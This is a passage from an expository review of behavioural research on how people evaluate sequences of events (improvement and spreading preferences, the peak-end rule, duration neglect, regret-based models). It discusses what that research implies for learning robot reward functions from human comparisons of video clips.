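People who like improvement have a positive β, and people who like even spreading have a negative σ. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

Let an evening at home be worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2. Plan A is (1, 0, 0), with a total of 1. Its running totals are 1, 1 and 1, whereas an even spread would give ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Subtracting the actual running totals from the even ones gives differences of −⅔, −⅓ and 0. The differences for the other plans are calculated the same way, and the last one is always 0.

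| Plan | d(1) | d(2) | Sum | Sum ignoring signs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0, 0) | −⅔ | −⅓ | −1 | 1 | 1 − β + σ |
| B (0, 1, 0) | ⅓ | −⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | 1 + ⅔σ |
| C (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + β + σ |
| D (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2β + 2σ |

B beats A by β − σ/3, which is positive for anyone who likes both improvement and even spreading. C beats D only if β + σ is negative, so the wish for even spreading must be stronger than the wish for improvement. If β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3, plans A to D are worth 0.6, 0.8, 2.8 and 2.6, so the model favours B over A and C over D, as most students did.

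But Loewenstein and Prelec expected a different kind of person to be typical. By analogy with loss aversion, they predicted that β would be larger than −σ, and someone for whom that is true never switches from B to C. The averages in their first rating study were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13. With those numbers, B scores 0.32 higher than A, and D still scores 0.15 higher than C. The formula therefore explains why the lobster narrows the gap and why people with a strong taste for spreading switch, but it predicts that someone with the average values would not switch.

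Of the two extra terms, only the spreading term conflicts with the additive assumption. The improvement term on its own only changes the weights. For three events, the weights become 1 − β, 1 and 1 + β, so a person with σ = 0 is still adding, with later events counting for more. This person would fail the reordering test but pass the shared-step test, so a preference for improvement is evidence against equal weights but not against adding. A preference for spreading is evidence against adding, because the spreading term uses the absolute value of d(t), which depends on the whole sequence at once.

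### How well the formula fits

Loewenstein and Prelec estimated β and σ for each of 52 museum visitors, who rated sequences of five weekends from 1 to 10. Each visitor rated all 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. By these estimates, 40 of the 52 liked improvement and 35 liked even spreading. Only 22 showed the predicted pattern of liking both but improvement more strongly, though chance would have produced about six or seven.

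With the moderate weekend's value fixed halfway between the others, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. The correlation for constant discounting was 0.38, and only because it could give later weekends more weight. When the researchers allowed it only to favour the present, the correlation fell to 0.08. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the formula has two adjustable numbers and discounting has one. The comparison also left out a sum with freely varying weights, which would have been the most informative alternative.

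The visitors' favourite order was moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable, which they rated 7.3 on average, but the formula predicted only 6.0. It also predicted ratings that were too high for every sequence with two boring weekends in a row. Neighbouring events seem to matter after all, in addition to the longer-range effect found with the five-weekend dinners.

Since all 30 sequences contained the same events, this study couldn't test what happens when one event changes and the rest stay fixed. A further study with 57 visitors could, because it used 18 sequences from the first study and 18 richer ones, which had two very enjoyable weekends and only one boring one, and some sequences in the two sets differed in a single weekend. If people judge sequences by adding up their events, their ranking of the sequences with a boring third weekend should stay the same when that weekend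 becomes very enjoyable in every one.

In 29 of 36 comparisons, the sequence's relative standing moved in the direction predicted by a wish to spread enjoyment evenly, as it did in 13 of the 14 comparisons where the move was statistically significant. For example, a very enjoyable final weekend improved the relative standing of a sequence that began with its best weekend and then went downhill, but hurt one whose fourth weekend was already very enjoyable. Statistical tests rejected independence for every weekend except the first. This is better evidence against adding than the dinners, because it covers many sequences and does not depend on one vivid example.

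In the same study, the researchers paired each sequence with its mirror image, which swaps very enjoyable and boring weekends and reverses the order. Average ratings in the two sets matched closely, with a correlation of 0.92. Loewenstein and Prelec count this as strong support for their formula. But a plain sum whose weights rise steadily predicts the same match, so the result supports the improvement term but provides no evidence about spreading.

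### Wages, cash and the way of asking

Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, found that people preferred improvement even when it cost them money. Frederick and Loewenstein report that 83 per cent of respondents in that study preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. The falling salary pays the same total but more of it early, so a worker could save the early surplus and end up with more to spend. Loewenstein and Prelec report that pointing this out made little difference.

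The result does not hold for money in general. Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, asked 520 British adults about money with no stated source. Offered £600, £400 and £200 over three years or the same amounts in the opposite order, 75 per cent chose the falling sequence. Offered rising payments or a constant £400 a year, 86 per cent chose the constant payments. Scholten and colleagues note that the wage studies used larger amounts, showed bar charts and recruited museum visitors, but they do not know which difference is responsible. People may also expect wages to rise. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preferences For Sequences of Consumption with that of Money*, try to explain the difference by which goals are salient when people choose.

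The order people favour can depend on how they are asked, even when the events are the same. Frederick and Loewenstein repeated the French and Greek dinners with 340 people. When asked which order they preferred, 51 per cent wanted the French dinner last, but only 37 per cent chose that order when asked which they would pay more for. In another study, participants considered an experiment that involved an electric shock, putting a hand in ice water and a dull counting task on successive days. Given a choice, 73 per cent wanted the worst task first, but other participants demanded the same pay for either order.

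When people built their own sequences, the preference for improvement mostly disappeared. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 100 potential jurors to distribute 30 free massages over eight years. Nearly half spread them evenly, and more of the rest put them early than late. The researchers suggest that when people choose between ready-made sequences, they notice little more than which one improves and which one worsens. People also choose between ready-made sequences in reward learning, so they may focus on trends there too.

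### Rival explanations

Scholten and Read argue that even if people often prefer money sooner, they are not simply discounting and adding. In their tradeoff model, a person compares the options' total amounts and their average delays, then weighs the advantage in money against the advantage in time.

Read and Scholten (2012), in *Tradeoffs Between Sequences*, tested whether adding the same payment to both options changes people's choices. Of 132 online workers, 20 per cent chose $400 in 50 weeks over $300 today. When both options also included $350 in four weeks, 27 per cent chose the later option. In any model that adds up the values of the separate payments, the shared $350 cancels out. In the tradeoff model, it changes the average delays from 0 and 50 weeks to about 2 and 28, so the extra wait counts less against the later option. The shift is small, and the reported test statistic of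 3.86 only just reaches the usual 5 per cent level. Read and Scholten also kept the preference for even spreading in their model.

*FORRT's Tradeoffs between sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2023 replication of the paper's wider set of findings. Three of the four expected effects appeared at the first attempt and all four at the second.

Scholten and colleagues later revised the model to assume that people care how soon the money accumulates. In one choice, people could receive $1,000 in two years, or $500 in one year and another $500 in three. The split payment is worth more at any constant discount rate other than zero, but 71 per cent of 429 Americans chose the single payment, which delivers the whole sum a year earlier.

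In an experiment with 703 British adults, 43 per cent chose a similar split payment, £300 in one year and £300 in three, over £600 in two years. In a separate group, whose table showed "£0" in the years without a payment, 61 per cent chose the split payment. Printing the zeros changed the description of the options but not their totals, much as with the dinner at home.

Scholten and colleagues then compared the models person by person, using 26 choices from each. On average, the probability that a person's choices came from the tradeoff model was 0.54, against 0.17 for discounting and adding, and 0.16 and 0.12 for two versions of Loewenstein and Prelec's formula. In a later experiment with 239 students, who had a chance of receiving real campus food credit, the probability fell to 0.36 for the tradeoff model and rose to 0.29 for discounting and adding. Adding therefore describes a fair number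 of people reasonably well, at least for money, though the share may depend on the setting. When the researchers also included a model of purely random choice, it ranked second in the hypothetical experiments, which suggests that many answers followed no rule very closely.

Adding a payment to an option can even make people less likely to choose it. Scholten and Read (2014) found that fewer people chose £75 today over £100 in a year when the £75 came with another £5 in a year. They blamed the steep fall from £75 to £5. *Better is worse, worse is better* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) tested that explanation by putting the small payment first, so that the sequence rose. Of the students who chose between 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, 82 per cent took the 200. In another group, the 200 yuan came with an extra 5 yuan one week earlier, and only 48.5 per cent took it. A preference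 for rising sequences should have made this option more popular. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the extra payment draws attention to the amounts and away from the delays, though they did not test this directly.

If that is right, the standard model's problem goes beyond its assumption that people add. The model also assumes that people work out a separate value for each option, but people who compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays may never do so.

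### From dinners to clips

All these people were planning events in their own lives, and some of their reasons do not apply to someone judging a robot. Loewenstein and Prelec trace the preference for improvement partly to savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good, and to dread. A contractor comparing two clips will not experience the events in either. The dispute about money matters even less here, because a robot's early progress cannot earn interest as money can.

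Other reasons for preferring sequences that improve could also apply to clips. Loewenstein and Prelec mention contrast, which makes a good moment seem better after a bad one, and the extra weight of recent events in memory, which also affects how people rate past episodes. Frederick and Loewenstein add extrapolation, where people assume that a rising sequence will keep rising. Extrapolation seems especially plausible for clips. A robot that starts clumsily and ends smoothly appears to be learning the task, and a viewer might prefer that clip because they expect the robot to do well in the next minute.

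Viewers have a less obvious reason to want good events evenly spaced. People space out fancy dinners because they want something to enjoy in each part of the month, but a viewer has no such stake in when the robot makes progress. Viewers might still prefer steady movement to a burst followed by idling, perhaps because it looks more competent. That preference would violate the additive assumption in a similar way, but for a different reason.

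Loewenstein and Prelec expect people to judge events as a whole when the events are similar and close together, and a two-second clip fits that description better than two dinners a month apart. But their participants read a list that named every event, so a change in one weekend was easy to spot. Someone watching a clip has to pick out the events and may miss some.

The lobster design would need little change to work with clips. In one clip the robot moves forward at the start and then waits. In the other it waits, moves forward the same distance in the middle, and waits again. The robot ends in the same place in both clips, so an experimenter can add an identical final burst of progress to each. If viewers add up the steps, this addition should not change the percentage who prefer each clip.

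## How people judge an episode after watching or living through it

The people who planned dinners and weekends were reading lists of events that had not happened yet. A contractor who compares two clips has just watched them and must judge each as a whole. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement mostly with pain, unpleasant noise and short films. Much of their work tests what happens when a step is appended to an episode. They use the term temporal monotonicity for the principle that an extra bad moment must make an episode worse and an extra good one must make it better.

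*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) gives a simple argument for judging an episode by adding up its parts. Suppose a patient gets a painful injection every day. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth is measuring the suffering by adding up the pain of each injection.

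### Cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water twice, using a different hand each time. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15 °C. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one, and nobody told them that the trials differed in anything but the hand.

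The students reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra 30 seconds, it fell by about 2.7 points, but the water was still unpleasant.

The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long one. In a second run, without the dial, 24 of 37 chose it. Seventeen of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. These answers correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16), whereas their answers about which trial caused more discomfort overall correlated strongly (0.80). Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people could recall the durations but did not use them.

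The milder ending seems to have attracted them. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly.

Under the standard model, we would misinterpret these choices. Both trials begin with the same 60 seconds, so a split of 22 to 10 would imply that the extra half-minute has a positive total reward, about 0.79 if the rationality parameter is 1. This would mean that the students enjoyed water at 15 °C. Kahneman and colleagues believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, though they did not test this.

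### Judging someone else's discomfort

Studies of observers are closer to reward learning than studies of people's own pain, because a contractor judges what an agent does. In 1992 Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, one for every five minutes that a stranger had supposedly spent standing awkwardly or listening to a drill. The readers gave each episode an overall score. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the worst rating and the last one, given equal weight, accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the length of the episode added only 3 per cent. The readers also judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much milder than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

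The reliance on the worst and last moments became known as the peak-end rule, and the small role of length as duration neglect. For a series of ratings x₁ to xₙ, the rule and the sum are:

Sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Peak-end = ½ · (largest x + xₙ)

The table applies these and two other rules to three series. A higher number means a worse episode.

| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | 2-5-8-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
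| Sum | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Peak-end | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum plus the last change | 18 | 15 | 19 |

Every rule except the plain sum makes 2-5-8-4 milder than 2-5-8, so the readers' verdict doesn't prove that they used the peak and the end. The last row, from *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2000), describes someone who adds up every rating and also reacts to the final change, a rise of 3 in the first series and a fall of 4 in the second. This person takes full account of duration and still prefers the episode with more pain. *Duration neglect by numbers* (Liersch and McKenzie, 2009) uses the third series to separate peak-end from averaging, because only a peak-end judge would find 2-5-8-6 milder than 2-5-8.

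The readers' verdict could come from a sum if, for example, they treated 5 as neutral and counted anything lower as relief, but this is unlikely because the instructions defined 0 as no discomfort at all. With 5 as neutral, the series 2-5-8 totals 0, and the extra 4 improves the total by 1. Schreiber and Kahneman's experiments with unpleasant sounds also count against this explanation. Ariely and Loewenstein report that people in those experiments disliked longer sounds more, but the effect of extra length did not depend on how unpleasant the sound was. In a sum, that effect would depend on unpleasantness wherever the zero was.

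The other evidence about observers comes from doctors and nurses. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients to rate their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that took from four minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards the patient, the physician and the nurse each rated the procedure as a whole. The physician and the nurse had not seen the patient's ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and last moments dominated the overall ratings of both patients and clinicians, and that length had no significant effect on either. In a later extension of the study, for some patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. These patients had more discomfort in total but remembered the procedure more favourably.

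Most of the patients had taken sedatives, and *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000) sets out the researchers' disagreement about how much that matters. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that such drugs disturb the sense of time, and that only 17 per cent of the patients had none. Kahneman answers that the patients still reported an average peak of 7.7 out of 10, that the minute-by-minute questions kept them aware of time, and that the physicians, who had taken no drugs, neglected duration too. They reply that physicians know what the drugs do and may have allowed for the effects. That last doubt would not arise with clips, because a contractor doesn't have to guess what the robot will remember.

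An additive model can give extra weight to the last moment, as the peak-end rule requires, as long as all the clips have the same length. It can't give extra weight to the peak, because whether a moment is the peak depends on how bad the other moments are. Suppose the robot has three bumps in each clip, with severities 7, 1 and 3 in clip A and 5, 5 and 3 in clip B. The peak-end scores, which average the worst and last severities, are 5 and 4, so a peak-end viewer prefers B. If the last bump in both clips is replaced with a crash of severity 9, both scores become 9 and the viewer is indifferent. A viewer who adds up the severities prefers A by two points in either case. When both clips end in the same bad enough crash, the learner therefore can't infer anything about the earlier steps from a peak-end viewer's answers.

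### Peak, end and the plain average

Of these materials, short films are the most similar to clips. Fredrickson and Kahneman had 32 students watch plotless films, from penguins diving off a glacier to an amputation, while moving a slider to show how they felt. Each film had a version of about half a minute and another roughly three times as long, and each student saw only one of them. The longer versions of the unpleasant films got somewhat worse ratings, but the students' feelings also grew more negative as these films went on. With the peak and the end held constant, the correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for the unpleasant films and 0.06 for the pleasant ones. The average slider position stayed positive throughout the 100-second version of a film of waves breaking on a beach, but that version got a slightly lower overall rating than the short one.

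Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, and found a correlation of 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak-end score and people's overall evaluations. They call this effect large, and it held up across the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend and the variability, while duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did.

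A correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variance, far below Varey and Kahneman's 94 per cent. Their figure is probably higher partly because it describes scores averaged across many readers, which reduces the effect of individual disagreement.

The peak-end score and the average are hard to tell apart because they rise and fall together in most episodes. Varey and Kahneman's main set had 24 series, all of which climbed or fell in even steps. For a falling series such as 8-5-2, the peak-end score and the average are both 5. For a rising series, the peak-end score exceeds the average by half the total rise, so 2-5-8 has an average of 5 and a peak-end score of 8. A reader who averaged but also disliked things getting worse could give the same scores as a reader who looked only at the peak and the end. The peak and the end are also hard to separate in the unpleasant films, where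 they had a correlation of 0.91 and the end predicted almost nothing once the peak was known.

Group averages can also mislead, because a minority of peak-end judges can make the whole group look like peak-end judges. Liersch and McKenzie gave the same kind of lists to 37 students and got average scores that closely matched Varey and Kahneman's. These scores correlated almost equally well with the plain average (0.87) and with peak-end (0.84). In separate fits for each student, however, the plain average best described 59 per cent of the students, peak-end 19 per cent and the sum 5 per cent.

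The choice between these descriptions matters a great deal for reward learning. When two clips have the same number of steps, the average is the sum divided by that number, so averaging and adding always favour the same clip. In the logistic rule, the rationality parameter absorbs the division. If contractors average, the standard model will therefore predict their choices between clips of equal length well, even though it wrongly assumes that they add. The model won't predict those choices well if contractors judge by the peak and end. The meta-analysis doesn't settle which they do, since it finds averaging and peak-end about equally good descriptions.

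The rules can also give different rankings when clips differ in length, for instance if one ends early because the robot falls over. A viewer who averages may then prefer a clip with more bumps in total, because the bumps are spread over more time.

Duration can also matter within a clip. In two clips of equal length, a robot may be wedged behind the sofa for one second or for three. The average takes this difference into account, while the peak-end rule mostly ignores it. In a poster, Li and Lapate describe an online experiment in which 60 students watched sequences of four to seven emotional film clips. Each sequence lasted 6 to 32 seconds and mixed pleasant and unpleasant clips. The students' overall ratings showed a peak-end effect, driven by the negative moments, but they also depended on how long each clip lasted, so there was no duration neglect. The last moments had more influence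 in longer sequences, and Li and Lapate attribute this to a limit on how much people can combine. If that is right, the end effect may be modest in clips of one or two seconds, though all the sequences in the experiment were longer than that.

### When people do take duration into account

Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that duration neglect had a lot to do with how people understood the question they were asked. If a colleague who is wondering whether to visit the Grand Canyon asks how your trip was, the helpful answer describes a typical day. Saying "wonderful" because you had two full weeks of slightly better than average days would mislead them. People may interpret a request to rate an experience in the same way. They are also not used to reporting totals over time. Ariely and Loewenstein remark that nobody would know how to report the total windiness of a morning.

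They also thought that length is hard to judge without something to compare it with. When people rate a single long episode, they may compare it with other long episodes, in which case its length doesn't affect the rating.

To separate these influences, they ran four experiments with the same 27 unpleasant sounds, which lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some sounds kept a constant volume, while the volume of others rose, fell or changed direction. In the first experiment, students rated how annoying each sound was overall. In the second, they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. In the third, they rated it against a standard sound of medium volume and length, which they had heard eight times beforehand. In the fourth, they chose whether to hear the new sound or the standard one again later. The table gives the average weight of each property in the students' answers,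 on a common scale.

| Task | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the sound on its own | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Name a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rate it against the standard | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Choose between it and the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Duration had little weight only when students rated each sound on its own, the method most earlier studies had used. In the choice task, which is the most like reward learning, duration had nearly as much weight as the peak or the end. The exact weights depend on the sounds used, since a wider range of lengths would have made duration look more important.

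In all four experiments, students disliked sounds that got louder at the end more than sounds that got quieter, and this preference was about as strong when they chose between sounds as when they rated them. Comparing sounds did correct their neglect of overall duration, but that correction makes no difference when clips are equally long, and the ending can still affect those choices.

The choice task gives less clear evidence that the students departed from a sum. Peak, end and duration explained 56 per cent of the variation in their answers, while average volume, the slope at the end and duration explained 60 per cent. Someone who added up the annoyance of every second, giving later seconds more weight, might produce a similar pattern. Ariely and Loewenstein entered volume and duration as separate terms and did not test their product, which would equal the sum for a constant sound.

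In the joint comment, Kahneman objects to the experiment's design. Every student repeatedly heard sounds of three lengths, which he argues draws attention to length and suggests that it should matter. Life, he writes, is "not structured as a factorial design" (one that presents every combination of the properties under study). People usually experience one thing at a time, remember whether they liked it, and choose by that memory. The other two reply that the students who named a price heard one sound at a time, without a standard for comparison, and still gave duration considerable weight. They add that people often make repeated trade-offs involving time, such as when choosing a route home.

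Ariely and colleagues agree on much else, including that people remember an experience by a few salient features instead of replaying it, and that they take duration into account when something draws attention to it. They also agree that preferring an episode with extra pain at the end does not by itself show that people neglect duration.

A contractor's work resembles the experiment much more than it resembles daily life. Contractors judge hundreds of clips of one agent doing one task, and the clips differ in only a few ways. By Kahneman's own reasoning, those differences should become hard to overlook. Familiarity with the task may help too. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people can judge the duration of a single event when they know that kind of event well, because they can compare it with others. Contractors might therefore neglect duration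 more in their first answers than in later ones. Researchers could check this by comparing early and late answers in existing data.

The wording of the question could also matter. A person asked which of two drivers did better may reasonably compare how well each drove on average, without considering the total amount of good driving. Ariely and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Rinot and Zakay in which some people rated only how annoying each sound was, while others also estimated how long it had lasted. The second group's annoyance ratings depended more on length. An extra question would be easy to add, but its effect would need a separate test with clips.

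### Numbers and graphs

Varey and Kahneman's readers had all the ratings on the page in front of them, so weak memory can't explain why they neglected duration. Liersch and McKenzie thought the format might explain it, because people tend to estimate an average when they see a column of numbers but look at how much of the chart is filled in when they see a bar chart.

They gave one group of students the lists of numbers and another group the same ratings as bar charts. Every chart had room for ten bars, so a 15-minute episode filled three and left seven empty. A third group saw numbers in a grid with ten places, which also showed how long an episode could have been but did not draw the ratings as bars. The table gives the percentage of students whom each rule described best.

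| Format | Sum | Average | Peak-end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| Numbers in ten places | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Bar chart with ten places | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

With the charts, overall scores rose steadily with duration, and the sum became the most common rule. The grid of numbers had no such effect, so showing the maximum length was not enough to produce it. Liersch and McKenzie think the difference between the two number formats is probably due to chance, with some people averaging all the ratings and others averaging only the peak and the end. But the difference is large, and if it is real, a minor change of layout can switch most readers from the first rule to the second.

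In a further experiment, the researchers cut each chart off at the end of the episode. The share of students who used the sum fell from 33 per cent to 13, and the share who averaged rose from 28 to 44. The students had apparently been judging what fraction of the frame was dark, which is proportional to the sum when the frame has a fixed size and to the average when the frame is only as long as the episode. To keep longer charts from attracting attention by their size, the researchers also tried a version in which every chart had the same width, regardless of its number of bars. Only 18 per cent of that group used the sum.

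In the first experiment, nearly nine in ten of those who saw charts said they had estimated by eye instead of calculating. This is the kind of process the standard model needs, a quick one that gives roughly the same answer as adding. But it depended on charts that showed the sum as an area, and even then about a third of the students gave judgements closer to the peak-end rule.

### Clips side by side, on a loop or as a plot

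None of these experiments used clips of an agent, and none varied all the ways an experimenter might show such clips. Still, their results make some predictions more plausible than others.

The closest evidence on showing two clips side by side comes from the experiments with a standard sound, where comparison more than doubled the weight of duration but did not remove the preference for a quieter ending. However, those students compared each sound with one they remembered. The cold-water students also compared two episodes from memory, and most chose the one with more pain. Nobody in these studies saw two episodes at once. If people could see that the longer episode was the shorter one with something unpleasant added, fewer would probably prefer it, for the same reason that they would take the dry towel. This is a conjecture, and it may apply only to pairs that are identical until one of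 them stops. Two different paths through a room are harder to compare, and a viewer watching both may miss a bump in one of them.

Replay should help to the extent that memory is the problem. In their second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman asked 96 students to rank films by how much each would add to the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a longer video. Half knew about the ranking while they watched, and the others learned of it only afterwards. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between length and rank was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Contractors are like the first group, since they know they will have to choose. But no one saw a film twice, so the experiment didn't test replay itself.

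The results from the lists of numbers suggest how people might judge clips if replay completely removed the burden on memory. Hardly any readers added the numbers, but most averaged them in the original format, and averaging ranks clips of equal length the same way adding does. However, peak-end was the most common rule in the grid format, which is a reason for caution.

A loop might also weaken the effect of the ending by making it seem less final. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study by Fredrickson in which pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. People's feelings during the last session closely matched their judgment of the whole relationship if they thought the acquaintance was ending, but not if they expected to meet again. A clip often ends only because the experimenter cut the video there, with the robot still halfway across the room. Viewers who understand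 this may give the final frame no special weight. Experimenters could test this by telling some viewers that the task ends there and others that it continues.

Bewley and Lecue thought a static plot less likely than a video to produce a peak-end effect. The bar charts are the best evidence in favour of plots, but an experimenter can't copy them for clips of a robot, because each bar showed how bad one moment was, and those step-by-step values are what the learner is trying to discover. An experimenter can plot events instead, such as a mark for every bump along a time axis of fixed length, which would at least make their number visible. The more usual picture is the robot's path drawn on a map of the room. This could make duration neglect worse, because a robot that spends half the clip stuck behind the sofa leaves only a dot there.

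## Whether people judge the events in a clip or the quality of the decisions

A sum, an average and a peak-end score all use only the moments inside a clip. But a viewer can also consider where the agent started, where it is heading and what else it could have done. In chess, for example, a player gets no reward until the game ends, so the rewards in a ten-move clip from the middle of a game add up to zero whether the moves were brilliant or terrible. The standard model therefore predicts that a viewer comparing two such clips will choose at random, though anyone who knows chess would probably have a clear favourite.

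Knox and colleagues give chess, go and football as examples of this problem, along with tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much lower the expected reward is from the agent's actions than from the best available ones.

### From the regret of one step to the regret of a clip

The definition starts from the state value V*(s), the total future reward expected from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from there. Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. An agent in state s takes a step that earns a reward r and leads to state s′. Before the step, the most it could still collect was V*(s). Once it has chosen the step, the most it can collect is r + V*(s′). The regret of the step is the difference:

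regret(step) = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

The best available step has a regret of zero, and any worse step has a positive regret. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps. For a two-step clip that passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, this is

[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)]

The value of the middle state appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer clip, every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

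regret(clip) = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

Knox and colleagues keep the logistic rule for predicting choices but replace the difference in totals, R(A) − R(B), with regret(B) − regret(A). The new model still uses the partial return, but it also uses the values of the first and last states.

The first example from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) gives the regrets as 0 and 4. If both agents start five steps from the goal, for instance, the start has a value of −5. The first agent ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) =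 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each step away from the goal adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step needed to undo it. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip.

The second example is a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip the car starts safe, heads for the wall and is about to crash badly when the clip ends. In the other it starts about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape, −100 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The first clip has the higher partial return, 0 against −1, because the crash has not happened yet. But its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the second clip a scrape was the best outcome still possible, so the start is worth −1 and the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will agree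 with the regret model in both examples.

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above would count an agent's bad luck as regret. The general definition therefore replaces r + V*(s′) with its average over the action's possible outcomes. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 1 whether or not the ticket wins. In a clip where the ticket wins, the partial return is 98, and the standard model predicts that people will strongly prefer that clip to one in which the agent keeps its money.

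The two models make the same prediction whenever the state value changes by the same amount in both clips. Knox and colleagues note that this always happens when outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, after which there is nothing left to gain. In that case, it makes no difference which model the learner uses. The models can make different predictions for short segments cut from the middle of a run, which is the kind of clip that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

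### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices better by asking people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the driving of a delivery van. The van moved one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. A move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin took $1 off the cost of entering its cell, and a roadblock added $1. If the van drove into a house, it stayed where it was, but the charge for the move still applied. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either event ended the delivery.

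Participants learned these payoffs from written instructions and by driving the van on practice maps, each of which taught one or two rules. The instructions gave the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. After making two deliveries on the map used in the study, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers.

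The analysis covers only 50 of the 143 participants. The researchers removed 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, a threshold they chose after looking at a histogram of the scores. They removed another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips. Both models predict that people will avoid the sheep, so the second exclusion does not obviously favour either model. But the two exclusions removed almost two thirds of the participants, so the results describe people who had learned the payoffs well and were paying attention.

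The researchers chose from nearly 30 million possible pairs of clips and deliberately included many on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more informative, but the gap between the models may be larger in this study than it would be for an ordinary set of clips.

The researchers then collected a second batch only to help the partial return model, which had learned a very poor reward function from the first. Some of the new pairs compared a clip in which the delivery ended with one in which it did not. Others compared a clip that reached the end on its third move with a version that started one or two moves later and so finished sooner. Such pairs can show whether an extra move is good or bad in itself. The first batch could not, because both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. The paper reports 1,437 answers from the first batch and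 311 from the second, which together fall 64 short of its total of 1,812.

### How much better regret predicts the answers

If people judged clips only by the rewards within them, the values of the first and last states would make no difference once the partial returns were fixed. Knox and colleagues tested this separately on pairs in which the first clip earned exactly $1 less than the second and pairs in which it earned exactly $2 less, the only two groups with enough suitable answers. In both groups, people were more likely to prefer the first clip the more its change in state value exceeded the second's (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

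The researchers also used the average cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted answers that they had held back when fitting it. The last column of the table converts each loss into a probability. For example, a model that gave every actual answer a probability of 56 per cent would have a loss of about 0.57.

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
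| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
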